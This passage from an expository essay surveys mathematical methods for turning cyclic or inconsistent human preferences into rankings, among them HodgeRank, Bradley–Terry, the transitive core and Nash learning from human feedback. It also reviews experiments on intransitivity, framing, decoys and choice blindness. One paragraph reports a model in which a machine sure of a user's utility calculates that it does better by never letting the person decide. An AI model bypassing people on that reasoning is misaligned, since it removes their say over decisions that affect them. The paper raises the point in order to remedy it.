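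Suppose someone prefers A to B with strength 3, B to C with strength 2, and C to A with strength 1. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) lists several ways to get such numbers from data. One is to average the difference between two options' ratings. Another is to subtract the share of people who prefer one option from the share who prefer the other. A third, used in the Bradley–Terry model, is to take the logarithm of the odds that people choose one over the other. These measures can give different strengths for the same answers, so the choice of measure can affect the ranking.

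### Reversing the weakest arrow

The most direct method is to find the ranking that least contradicts the person's preferences. Three options have six possible rankings without ties, and the penalty for each is the total strength of the preferences it contradicts.

| Ranking, best first | Preferences contradicted | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | C over A | 1 |
| C, A, B | B over C | 2 |
| B, C, A | A over B | 3 |
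| A, C, B | B over C, C over A | 3 |
| B, A, C | A over B, C over A | 4 |
| C, B, A | A over B, B over C | 5 |

The ranking that requires the smallest change is A, B, C, which comes from reversing the weakest arrow, the preference for C over A. It keeps the other two preferences but omits the strengths of all three, which helped to select the order. A machine can't determine from the order alone whether to take B for certain or gamble on A and C.

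If the three strengths were equal, the first three rankings in the table would tie, and the method would give no basis for choosing among them. Long lists are also hard to compute. Twenty options have about 2.4 quintillion possible rankings. Some algorithms avoid checking them all, but the problem is NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the number of options.

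### Separating the ranking from the cycle

Jiang and colleagues propose a faster method, HodgeRank, which gives each option a score and tries to make the gaps between scores match the strengths. For this cycle, it looks for the scores that minimise

(s_A − s_B − 3)² + (s_B − s_C − 2)² + (s_C − s_A − 1)²

The total can't be zero, because the gaps around a loop always add up to 0 and the strengths add up to 6. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, so we can require the scores to sum to 0. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to s_A is zero, which gives

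2s_A − s_B − s_C = 3 − 1

Since s_B + s_C = −s_A, the left side is 3s_A, and A's score is 2/3. The same steps give 3s_B = 2 − 3 and 3s_C = 1 − 2, so B and C both score −1/3. When the data cover every pair equally, an option's score is the total strength of its wins minus the total strength of its losses, divided by the number of options. This is a version of the Borda count.

| Preference | Strength | Gap in scores | Remainder |
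|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B over C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C over A | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The remainder is a circle with a strength of 2 on every arrow. The Hodge decomposition, a theorem from geometry, guarantees that any set of arrows splits in exactly one way into a part that comes from scores and a part that only circulates. The squared strengths of the two parts add up to the squared strengths of the original arrows. Here the original total is 14, of which the scores account for 2 and the circle for 12. Jiang and colleagues treat the size of the remainder as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. By that measure this ranking is very unreliable, since it explains only a seventh of the squared total.

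If the machine then acts on the scores alone, it discards the circular part of the person's preferences. The preference for B over C disappears, and a preference of 1 for C over A becomes a preference of 1 for A over C. The ranking can also contradict more preferences than necessary. If the strength of C over A rises from 1 to 1.5, the scores become 1/2 for A, −1/3 for B and −1/6 for C. HodgeRank then ranks them A, C, B, which contradicts two of the person's three preferences, although reversing the weakest preference would still contradict only one.

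Jiang and colleagues also consider minimising the absolute errors instead of their squares, which makes the result less sensitive to a few extreme answers. For the original cycle, this method doesn't give a single ranking, because several sets of scores have the same total error of 6. Equal scores miss the three strengths by 3, 2 and 1, HodgeRank's scores miss them by 2 each, and scores that match the first two strengths exactly miss the third by 6.

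HodgeRank is more informative on longer lists, where it can show which parts of a ranking to trust. Jiang and colleagues imagine a large group of gourmets who can't agree on how to order hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer any of the luxuries to any of the fast food. The cycles are then local, so the ranking of luxuries above fast food is sound, although the order within each category isn't.

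Cycles can also be too long to show up in any group of three. If people have compared each of six options only with its two neighbours in a ring, there are no triangles to check, but the ring may still be a cycle. The decomposition therefore splits the circular part into small loops and large ones. When every pair has been compared and the strengths add up exactly around every triangle, no larger loop can be inconsistent. Likewise, if every pair of currencies can be traded and no profit is possible from trading three in a circle, none is possible from a longer circle.

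In the Netflix data that Jiang and colleagues studied, more than 99% of the possible ratings were missing, but at least one viewer had rated both films in more than 99.78% of pairs. Large hidden loops were therefore unlikely. Few people could compare nearly every pair in a set of possible futures.

Michael Aird and Justin Shovelain suggest a similar approach for options that vary continuously, such as levels of wealth and security. They draw an arrow at every point showing which change the person would want from there and how strongly. If the arrows fit a utility function, they point towards higher utility. If they circulate, no utility function fits them, because a person could follow them around a loop, gaining utility all the way, and end up where they started. Aird and Shovelain propose removing the circulation with the Helmholtz theorem, a continuous analogue of the Hodge decomposition,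 but have not implemented this.

A commenter objected that wanting to move in a circle can be sensible, because someone may want to leave the city after a month there and return after a month in the country. The commenter would remove circulation only if each point represented a whole history of the world, but then it is hard to say what the arrows would mean.

### What a good method should preserve

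In *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, the pseudonymous researcher niplav (2023) discusses what we should want from a method for resolving inconsistent preferences. niplav represents preferences as graphs with arrows between options. No arrow between two options means that the person can't compare them, and arrows in both directions mean indifference. Three options allow 512 different graphs, counting arrows from an option to itself, but only six strict rankings. A method has to assign one or more of these rankings to each graph. niplav uses von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions as the target for convenience and does not endorse them as an ideal of rationality.

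niplav compares two methods. One finds the rankings that require the fewest edits to the graph, where an edit adds or removes an arrow and a reversal counts as two. The other gives every arrow a strength of 1, runs HodgeRank and sorts the options by score.

| Criterion | Fewest edits | HodgeRank |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves consistent preferences alone | Yes | Yes |
| Is fast on long lists | No | Yes |
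| Gives a single result | No | Only if it may include ties |
| Keeps each consistent part in at least one result | No | No |
| Keeps a group on top if all its members beat everything else | Yes | In every case tested |

The first method can produce several equally close rankings, and a machine that has to act would need another rule to choose among them. If the person has compared nothing, every ranking is equally close. In an earlier draft, *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, niplav found that graphs of four options have about 3.4 closest rankings on average, and that the average rose with the number of options.

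The fourth criterion applies when someone has consistent preferences within groups of options, such as fruits and dairy products, but not among foods in general. It seems reasonable to ask that a repair keep the order within each group, but neither method always does. Suppose a person prefers W to X and to Y, prefers X and Y to Z, and prefers Z to W, but can't compare X and Y. The preference for Z over W belongs to two cycles, and reversing it breaks both, so the method of fewest edits always reverses it, even if it was the preference the person had thought about most.

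niplav proves that keeping every consistent part conflicts with returning a manageable number of rankings. Take ten cycles of three options each and stack them, so that the person prefers everything in a higher cycle to everything in a lower one. A consistent part can include two options from each cycle but never all three. There are three ways to pick two options from a cycle, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 consistent parts that can't be made any larger.

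Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in each cycle, so it can contain at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of these parts. Preserving all 59,049 therefore takes at least 58 rankings. For n cycles, at least 1.5ⁿ rankings are needed, so a hundred cycles, with only 300 options, would require more than 400 quadrillion. No fast algorithm can list them all, although niplav notes that the list may have a compact description. A method that returns one ranking must sometimes contradict judgements that were consistent with each other.

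HodgeRank also rewards raters who exaggerate when the data come from several people. In niplav's example, one rater rates option A at 4 and B at 3, another rates B at 4 and C at 3, and a third rates C at 4 and A at 3. HodgeRank then gives all three options a score of 0. If the first rater instead rates A, B and C at 5, 3 and 1, the scores become 1, 0 and −1, which match that rater's own ranking.

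Neither method can handle lotteries. Suppose someone prefers a 75% chance of Cardiff to a 25% chance, with Amsterdam otherwise, but also prefers a 30% chance of Cardiff to a 70% chance. The first preference suggests an arrow from Cardiff to Amsterdam, and the second suggests the reverse. niplav considered recording every preference between lotteries separately, but there are infinitely many, and niplav found no method for making them consistent. So these methods can restore completeness and transitivity but not independence, which a utility function also requires. We can use HodgeRank's scores as utilities to weigh risks only if the preference strengths it starts from already measured what a standard gamble measures.

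### How the Bradley–Terry model handles a cycle

The Bradley–Terry model gives every option in a symmetric cycle the same score, as the example from Dong and colleagues showed. This happens because the best-fitting scores make each option's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. Suppose people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 70% of the time, and the data contain 100 comparisons of each pair. Each option wins 70 times against one rival and 30 times against the other, for a total of 100. Equal scores predict the same total, with 50 wins against each rival. The model therefore predicts 50% for every pair, although predicting the more common choice in each pair would be correct 70% of the time.

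An uneven cycle produces a misleading ranking. If we read the strengths 3, 2 and 1 as logarithms of odds, people choose A over B about 95% of the time, B over C 88% and C over A 73%. With equal numbers of comparisons, the fitted model predicts about 60%, 53% and 38% for the same choices. It ranks A first and B slightly ahead of C, whereas HodgeRank ties B and C. Reward models learn only from the pairs developers collect, so a missing pair can hide a cycle completely. In the 70% example, if nobody compares C with A, the model fits the remaining data perfectly and predicts that people choose A over C 84% of the time, when they would actually choose C 70% of the time.

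### Keeping only the safe comparisons

Some methods leave conflicts unresolved. Nishimura (2012), in *The transitive core*, asks what an outsider who wants to improve someone's welfare can safely conclude from that person's preferences when they contain cycles. If satisfying any preference counted as an improvement, the outsider could make the person better off without limit by replacing C with B, B with A, A with C and so on, which is absurd.

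Nishimura's answer is to rank x at least as high as y only if two things hold for every option z:

- if the person likes z at least as much as x, they also like z at least as much as y;
- if the person likes y at least as much as z, they also like x at least as much as z.

The preference for A over B in the cycle fails this test. The person likes C better than A, so to pass they would also have to like C at least as much as B, but they like B better. The other two preferences fail in the same way, whatever their strengths, so the transitive core leaves A, B and C incomparable. If the person likes a fourth option, D, less than each of the others, all three comparisons with D pass. A machine using the core could then avoid D but would have no basis for choosing among A, B and C.

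Nishimura proves that this is the only rule that satisfies six conditions, two of which explain what happens to the cycle. The first requires that the ranking not depend on the options' names, and the second forbids ranking x at least as high as y unless the person does. If the rule ranked A at least as high as B, it would also have to rank B at least as high as C and C at least as high as A, because the three options have identical positions in the cycle. Transitivity would then rank B at least as high as A, which the second condition forbids because the person strictly prefers A to B. The rule therefore cannot rank any of the three options against each other.

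The core can also include preferences that the person never expressed. Suppose the sugar-taker can't taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, and so is indifferent within each pair, but prefers three lumps to one. Three lumps then rank above two in the core, because the person likes three better than one but doesn't like two better than one. By similar reasoning, two lumps rank above one. Comparisons with a third cup thus reveal differences too small for the person to taste directly.

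When there are no ties, a preference stays in the core only if no third option forms a cycle with it. With a hundred options, each preference is tested against 98 others, and one careless answer about C can remove a firm preference for A over B. The core is therefore best suited to data with few mistakes, or to decisions where doing nothing is acceptable.

### Several utilities at once

A person may also have incomparable options because they care about several things. Suppose three flats have the following scores:

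| Flat | Price | Comfort | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Flat A beats flat B on price and location, B beats flat C on price and comfort, and C beats A on comfort and location. Someone who always takes the flat that wins on more criteria will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. They have made no mistakes, and the ranking on each criterion is consistent by itself.

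*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proposes that a machine learn a list of utilities for each option instead of a single number. One option is then better than another only if it dominates the other, for example by being better on every utility. None of the three flats dominates another, so the machine would treat them as incomparable. A flat that scored 0 on everything would still be worse than each of them. A stricter rule keeps only options that are best on at least one utility, which would exclude a flat that was second-best on everything.

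The utilities don't have to be specified in advance. In one simulation by Benavoli and colleagues, a person with two hidden utilities could choose more than one option. This person kept only the first of two options with utilities of (9.47, 3.05) and (7.25, 1.79), but kept both when the utilities were (9.47, 3.05) and (9.1, 8.88), since each option was better on one utility. From 100 such choices among 60 options, the machine recovered the shape of both utilities.

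Those data are richer than the usual comparisons, in which people have to pick one option. Benavoli and colleagues show the problem with making someone choose between incomparable options. Suppose that on two considerations, X has utilities of 10 and 0, Y has utilities of 0 and 8, and the person weighs the considerations a little differently each day. If the first gets a weight of 0.6, X is worth 6 and Y is worth 3.2, so they pick X. If it gets a weight of 0.4, X is worth 4 and Y is worth 4.8, so they pick Y. A machine that assumes a single utility would treat these switches as random errors.

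In Benavoli and colleagues' model, the machine can either act by itself or let the person decide. If it has no uncertainty in its estimate of the person's utility and treats every contrary choice as an error, it will calculate that it does better by never asking. Allowing people to answer "I can't compare these" removes this reason to bypass them. Christiano and colleagues offered such an answer in their 2017 experiment but dropped the pairs that received it from the data, whereas Benavoli and colleagues would have the machine learn from them.

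Anyone who uses a list of utilities still has to decide how many to include and what rule to use for choosing among the options that remain. Whether it is reasonable to have incomparable options is a separate, philosophical question.

### Looking for a mix that no rival beats

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023, does not use scores. A model takes two answers to the same prompt and predicts how often people would choose one over the other. Because it takes both answers together, it can represent a cycle. Training then searches for a mix of answers that no single answer or other mix beats more than half the time on average. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that such a mix exists. In practice, training also penalizes drifting too far from an earlier model, as in ordinary RLHF.

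For the cycle in which each option beats the next 70% of the time, suppose a language model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. A rival that always gives A ties with A, beats B 70% of the time and beats C 30% of the time. Since the probabilities add up to 1, it wins with probability

0.5a + 0.7b + 0.3c = 0.5 + 0.2(b − c)

This is at most one half only if b is no larger than c. By the same calculation, c must be no larger than a for a rival that always gives B, and a must be no larger than b for a rival that always gives C. Together these conditions mean that a, b and c must be equal, so the only solution is to give each answer a third of the time.

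The Bradley–Terry model also treats the three answers as equal, but it gives a language model that mixes them evenly the same score as one that always answers A, even though people would choose C over A 70% of the time.

Uneven cycles have more surprising solutions. With the earlier probabilities of 95%, 88% and 73%, the mix is about 35.8% A, 21.7% B and 42.5% C. C gets the largest share, even though reversing the weakest arrow ranks it last and HodgeRank ranks it joint last. Because A beats B so heavily, any mix with much B would lose to a rival that always gave A, and C is the only answer that beats A.

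A mix makes sense for a chatbot that answers similar questions millions of times, but it is harder to justify for a one-time decision. If an AI draws lots among three career plans and picks A, a person who prefers C to A will probably still be dissatisfied, even if the lottery was fair.

### What the choices can't reveal

Each of these methods uses only the recorded choices. Two people with identical records therefore get identical results, even if one considers choosing C over A a mistake and the other considers choosing A over B a mistake. More computing power can't distinguish them, because the records don't show which choice each person considers a mistake.

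The strengths of the preferences don't settle which one to reverse either. One of niplav's reasons for studying the problem is that an AI assistant might find that a user with a gambling addiction has cyclic preferences and keeps losing money because of them. Suppose this user prefers an evening at the casino to saving the money (strength 3), saving the money to a family holiday (strength 2), and the holiday to the casino (strength 1). Reversing the weakest preference puts the casino first, and so does HodgeRank. But the user may attribute the strongest preference to the addiction and want to be rid of it. Reversing that preference instead ranks saving first, the holiday second and the casino last.

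A commenter on niplav's earlier draft similarly argued that people's preferences about their own preferences should help decide how to resolve a conflict. Armstrong's research agenda accounts for such preferences through its weights. An algorithm could do the same, for instance by penalizing the reversal of some arrows more than others, but it would first have to ask the user which reversals to penalize more.

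## Experiments on how people's choices depart from coherence

Methods that repair a cycle assume that the person's preferences really are cyclic. But people who face the same choice twice often choose differently, so a recorded cycle may come from a slip or from a change of mind partway through the questions. If it was a slip, asking again is enough, and someone whose tastes change from day to day may be coherent on each of those days. Psychologists and economists have spent more than fifty years trying to distinguish these cases from truly cyclic preferences.

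### Lotteries designed to produce cycles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky used five lotteries, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4. Each step along the list raised the chance by 1/24 and cut the prize by 25 cents. Participants saw the chances as sections of a wheel, where a difference of 1/24 is hard to make out, so someone comparing neighbouring lotteries might choose the one with the bigger prize. The difference in chances between the first and last lotteries is obvious, so the same person might choose the last for its better chance. Those choices would form a cycle, much like the sugar-taker's.

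Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept the eight who seemed most prone to this pattern. Each faced every pair of lotteries 20 times, with other choices in between. Tversky counted one lottery as preferred to the other if the participant chose it more than half the time, and concluded that some participants had cyclic preferences.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober object to this way of counting in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). They describe an academic adviser who always meets a student at the closer of two places. She teaches beside the alumni centre on Mondays, beside the library on Wednesdays and opposite the coffee shop on Fridays. Over the weeks she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. These totals form a cycle, although her ranking on any given day is by distance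 and so can't contain one.

Choices can also look incoherent because they are pooled across different people. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) examines the choices of 31 people among 17 snacks. The pooled choices violate a probabilistic version of transitivity for some groups of three snacks, but a separate yes-or-no task shows that the participants had quite different tastes.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore ask whether changing rankings could explain the data. A single ranking contains at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so the three choice rates can't add up to more than 2, however often a person's ranking changes. The adviser's rates add up to exactly 2. The 70% rates in the earlier example of a symmetric cycle add up to 2.1, so changing rankings alone couldn't produce them.

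Six of Tversky's eight participants exceeded at least one limit of this kind, but only one did so by more than chance could easily explain. Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using three sets of five lotteries. Only one student exceeded the limits significantly, in two of the three sets. In simulations with randomly drawn choice rates that broke the limits, the test detected 77% of the violations. Real cycles may well break the limits by less than these random rates did, so the test could detect a smaller share of them.

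Both experiments also forced participants to choose, so they could not report that they were indifferent between two options or unable to compare them. Someone who has no preference among three lotteries will pick more or less at random from each pair. The three pairwise choices can form eight patterns, two of which are cycles, so a person who flips a coin each time will produce a cycle a quarter of the time.

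### Finding the errors

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably Intransitive Preferences*, looked for lotteries that would produce more cycles than this. In one of their sets, each lottery has three equally likely prizes:

| Lottery | Prizes |
|---|---|
| X | £15, £15, £3 |
| Y | £10, £10, £10 |
| Z | £27, £5, £5 |

If the lotteries are independent, X pays more than Y two-thirds of the time, Y pays more than Z two-thirds of the time, and Z pays more than X five-ninths of the time. Someone who always takes the lottery with the better chance of paying more therefore has cyclic preferences.

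A hundred students at the University of Warwick made each choice twice, and each played out one randomly selected decision for real money. Across ten sets of lotteries, 26.5% of the patterns were cycles, barely more than random choice would produce, but the set in the table produced about 60%. In most of the cycles, students chose Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z, the reverse of the cycle just described, so they were not simply picking the likelier winner.

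Asking each question twice helps show which cycles were errors. Students gave the same three answers both times in 366 of 1,000 cases, and 117 of those repeated patterns were cycles. For the set in the table, the share was 84%. The half of the students who changed their answers least averaged 6.2 cycles out of a possible 20, while the other half averaged 4.6. If errors had caused most of the cycles, one would expect the reverse.

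Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, also measured each person's error rate. Birnbaum points out that the limit of 2 can mislead in both directions. Suppose someone always ranks X above Y and Y above Z, but errs in 10% of choices between neighbours and 30% of choices between X and Z. The rates around the cycle are then 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, which add up to 2.1 and fail the test, although the person's ranking never changes. Now suppose someone prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X a third of the time, has the reverse cycle a third of the time, and ranks them X, Y, Z otherwise. The rates are then two-thirds, two-thirds and one-third, which add up to about 1.67 and pass the test, although the person is intransitive two-thirds of the time.

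Birnbaum's solution is to ask every question twice within a short session and assume that preferences stay fixed during it. Any reversal within the session is then an error. If a person makes errors at a rate e, the two answers will differ with probability

2e(1 − e)

so an error rate of 10% produces reversals 18% of the time. Differences that remain between sessions, after allowing for errors, count as changes of preference.

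Twenty-two students completed 30 sessions, facing each choice 60 times in all. Birnbaum left out two others who had answered almost at random. Seven of the 22 showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences, and 14 changed their preferences over time. One student had the same cycle an estimated 95% of the time, while another had one only 8% of the time. A third began with mostly transitive choices but repeated one cycle every time in the last eight sessions. This student's choice rates would still have passed the test based on the limit of 2.

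Birnbaum used four of Butler and Pogrebna's sets, with dollars in place of pounds, and got rather different results. After correcting both studies for errors, Birnbaum estimates that the most common cycle in the table's set accounted for 51% of preferences at Warwick but 2% in the new experiment. One possible explanation is that Birnbaum's students drew a single marble that determined the prize of either lottery, whereas the Warwick lotteries were independent.

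### What response times add

People usually decide quickly when they clearly prefer one option, and decide more slowly and make more mistakes when they are close to indifferent. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2023) uses this pattern to separate preferences from noise. Under its method, someone counts as preferring x to y only if, for any time limit, such as one second or two, at least as many of the choices made within that limit are for x as for y.

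In a later version of the paper, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) analyze two participants from an existing experiment. Participant 26 chose lottery A over B 55% of the time, B over C 80% of the time, and C over A 60% of the time. Participant 27's choices formed another loop of this kind, with rates of 65%, 90% and 60%. Both participants have cyclic preferences by Tversky's way of counting. The response times confirm all three of participant 27's preferences but only two of participant 26's, so participant 26's cycle might be noise.

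The researchers applied the method to two experiments, one with 60 people and one with 30. They could establish every preference in about 21% of the loops of options in the larger experiment and 54% in the smaller one. Of those loops, 19% in the larger experiment and 14% in the smaller one were genuine cycles. Proven cycles therefore make up about 4% and 8% of all the loops, though some of the loops that the method couldn't settle may also be cycles.

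Alós-Ferrer and colleagues argue that no model with transitive preferences and noise can explain these cycles. Their method allows for a very wide range of noise, but it assumes that equally strong preferences take equally long to act on, whichever option they favour. If people pick the larger prize quickly out of habit and pick the better chance only after some thought, the method could wrongly classify the habit as a preference.

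*A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo, 2013) also provides evidence against cycles, from an experiment that should have been good at finding them. The experiment first measured how 54 students weighed differences between sums of money, then used each student's answers to build lotteries for which leading theories of intransitive choice predicted a cycle. In 14 tests, between 5.6% and 18.6% of students cycled, and random errors could account for these cycles.

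It seems likely that some people have cyclic preferences over some lotteries, but that most recorded cycles disappear or change when people are asked again. A designer who finds a cycle should repeat the question before applying any formula for removing it. Repeating a question is easy when it involves small sums of money. It would be much harder to ask someone 60 times which of two careers they would prefer, and after the first few times they would probably just repeat the answer they remembered.

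### The Allais paradox as two inequalities

Departures from independence are easier to produce. In the Allais paradox, people take the certain 100 million francs in the first choice, but in the second they prefer the 10% chance of 500 million to the 11% chance of 100 million. If a utility function u represents the first preference, with outcomes in millions, it must satisfy

u(100) > 0.10·u(500) + 0.89·u(100) + 0.01·u(0)

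Subtracting 0.89·u(100) from both sides gives

0.11·u(100) > 0.10·u(500) + 0.01·u(0)

The second preference requires

0.10·u(500) + 0.90·u(0) > 0.11·u(100) + 0.89·u(0)

and subtracting 0.89·u(0) from both sides gives

0.10·u(500) + 0.01·u(0) > 0.11·u(100)

This is the first inequality reversed. If we set u(0) to 0, the first choice requires 500 million to be worth less than 1.1 times as much as 100 million, and the second requires it to be worth more than that, so no utility function for money, however risk-averse, fits both choices.

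How often people choose this way depends on the experiment's design. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reviewed 81 experiments and called the effect fragile. It tends to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical, and when the middle prize is close to the top one. With some other lotteries, people tend to make the opposite pair of choices.

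Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, found that 80% of 95 people chose 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain over an 80% chance of 4,000. When the researchers divided both chances by four, 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Independence requires the preference to stay the same, because each new lottery is the old option mixed with a 75% chance of nothing. Random errors in people's choices can also produce this pattern, even when their underlying preferences satisfy independence.

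But dividing the chances by four also divides the gap in expected utility by four, so noise influences choices more. In the Bradley–Terry model, a choice rate of 80% corresponds to a utility gap of 1.39. A quarter of that is 0.35, which corresponds to a rate of 59%. A researcher who saw the share choosing the safer option fall from 80% to 59% might conclude that people had violated independence, even though their preferences hadn't changed. This simple kind of noise wouldn't bring the share down to the 35% that Kahneman and Tversky observed, but it could explain smaller drops.

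In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by asking 900 people for the amounts that would make two options equally good. The answers showed no systematic departure from independence. The researchers also showed how noise could produce the common ratio effect in choices by people whose preferences satisfy independence.

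This explanation doesn't transfer easily to Allais's original example, where the gap in expected utility is the same in both choices. Noise could produce the paradox there only if it affected the two choices differently, for instance because a certain outcome is easier to evaluate. Noise also doesn't explain the results of the experiment by Baillon and colleagues. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory predicted that students would be indifferent in all the final choices, so every pattern would be equally common. The researchers could reject this prediction in 13 of the 14 tests, but they couldn't reject transitivity in any of them. Independence therefore looks like a less safe assumption than transitivity for someone building a utility function.

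### Choosing and pricing

People's preferences can depend on context even when the options stay the same. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two lotteries, one with a high chance of a moderate prize and one with a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer lottery but put a higher price on the riskier one. Researchers call this a preference reversal, and many cite it as evidence that people construct their preferences when asked for them.

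In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) argue that a gap between people's choices and the prices they give doesn't establish that their preferences changed. Suppose everyone slightly prefers the safer of two lotteries. They choose it 90% of the time, but they find pricing harder, so their prices favour it only 60% of the time. A researcher would find a gap of 30 percentage points, although nobody's preference had changed.

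The researchers gathered 323 earlier experiments and 424 more from two recent papers. In roughly 70% to 80% of them, people looked more cautious when choosing than when pricing, as the older literature claims. But 80% to 90% of the experiments were statistically consistent with stable preferences once the researchers allowed for noise and differences between people.

O'Donoghue and colleagues got a different answer when they used more of the data. The two recent papers had collected choices and valuations from the same people, so they could compare each person's choice with that person's own stated value. Assuming that tastes and errors follow bell curves, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data. People tended to be more cautious when choosing than when valuing if the alternative to a certain amount was a lottery with two outcomes, but more cautious when valuing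 if the lottery had three.

The rejection could also mean that the bell curves were wrong. If the rejection is right, a value-learning system can't convert prices into choices by adding a fixed correction, because the correction would depend on the type of lottery. The system would do better to collect both prices and choices and treat any conflict between them as unresolved.

### Framing and decoys

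Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72% took the certain option. A second group chose between 400 deaths for certain and a one-third chance that nobody would die. The options were the same as the first group's, but only 22% took the certain one.

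Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the question in 36 samples with more than 6,000 people and found the effect again, but about half as large. Researchers disagree about what it means. Mandel (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?*, argues that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", in which case the two descriptions aren't equivalent. The effect disappeared when Mandel wrote "exactly 200", but other researchers have since found framing effects that persist after such clarification.

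If Mandel is right, describing constructed alternatives more precisely removes the conflict. But if the critics are right, two precise and accurate descriptions of the same option can still lead to different choices, and whoever writes the question has to pick one.

Adding a decoy, an option that few people want, can make a similar option more popular. Simonson and Tversky (1992), in *Choice in Context*, offered people a choice between six dollars and an elegant pen, and 36% took the pen. Another group could also choose a second, less attractive pen. Hardly anyone took it, but the share who chose the elegant pen rose to 46%, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

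Decoys don't always change people's choices. In *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014), Yang and Lynn report 91 attempts to produce a decoy effect, of which only 11 gave reliable results. The effect seems to be more common when options are presented as rows of numbers than as pictures or real products. This is a concern for anyone who plans to describe futures by listing their scores on a few features.

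Butler and Pogrebna's students chose between lotteries in pairs and also ranked all three lotteries in each set together. When students repeated a choice between two lotteries, they gave the same answer 68% of the time. But of those who had chosen the riskiest lottery over the certain amount, only 47% still ranked it higher when the third lottery was present. The repeated choices measure ordinary noise, so the drop from 68% to 47% is the part of the change to attribute to the third lottery.

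### Consistent answers from an arbitrary start

The experiments with swapped photographs that Hibbard cites are more worrying than the conflicting answers described so far, because people may not notice any conflict. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) had 120 people choose the more attractive of two faces in 15 pairs, and used a card trick to swap the chosen photograph for the other one in three of the pairs. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. The figure was no more than about a quarter even when it included everyone who later claimed to have suspected something. Some participants justified their supposed choice by citing a feature that the face they had actually chosen didn't have.

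Psychologists call this choice blindness. Little depended on the choice, and some participants may have noticed the swap but been too polite to mention it. However, the follow-up *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2014) suggests that politeness isn't the whole explanation. When people chose between the same faces again, those who had accepted a swap became more likely to pick the face they had originally rejected. A researcher who saw only the later choices would find a preference that the person could explain and had repeated, but that had begun with the experimenter's swap.

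Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, found something similar with prices. They had 55 business students write down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, say whether they would pay that price for each of several products, and then state the most they would pay. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet almost all the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball, and a highly rated wine more than an ordinary one. They ranked the products sensibly, but how much they offered depended on an unrelated number.

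Replications have been mixed. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated another of the original experiments, in which people named the payment they would require to listen to an unpleasant noise, and found a much weaker effect. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) tried to use an obviously random price to influence how much people valued a bottle of wine, and failed in a large sample. The $40 gap for a keyboard is therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect elsewhere. Still, where an arbitrary number does have an effect, checking one person's prices against each other won't reveal it. The original researchers could detect it only because different students had different numbers.

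Repeating the question doesn't solve this problem either. Two students in Birnbaum's experiment answered repeated questions the same way 99% of the time. Both also chose a certain $8 every time over a lottery that paid $10, $9 or $8. The lottery could never pay less than $8, so it is hard to believe that they wanted the certain $8 more. Birnbaum suggests that they always picked the option with the smaller spread, without comparing the prizes one by one. They might well have changed their answers if someone had pointed out that the lottery was at least as good, but a system that only measured consistency would rate them among its most reliable sources.

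Checking for transitivity within one set of options can miss inconsistencies between sets. In *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025), 76 people compared ways of dividing a budget, and 69 of them showed no cycles within any group of options. Only 26 kept the same order when the researchers altered all the options by the same formula. A designer who used a single group would have obtained a coherent ranking from nearly everyone, but most of those people would have given a different ranking for a different group.

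Elicitation therefore needs to vary how questions are asked as well as repeat them. Repeating a question within a session gives an estimate of the error rate, but it also repeats any influence that the wording, format or starting number had on the first answer. To measure that influence, designers have to vary these features at random, between people or between sessions, and see whether the utilities change. This requires more questions and can only detect the influence of features the designers thought to vary.

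## Experiments in which people revise their inconsistent choices

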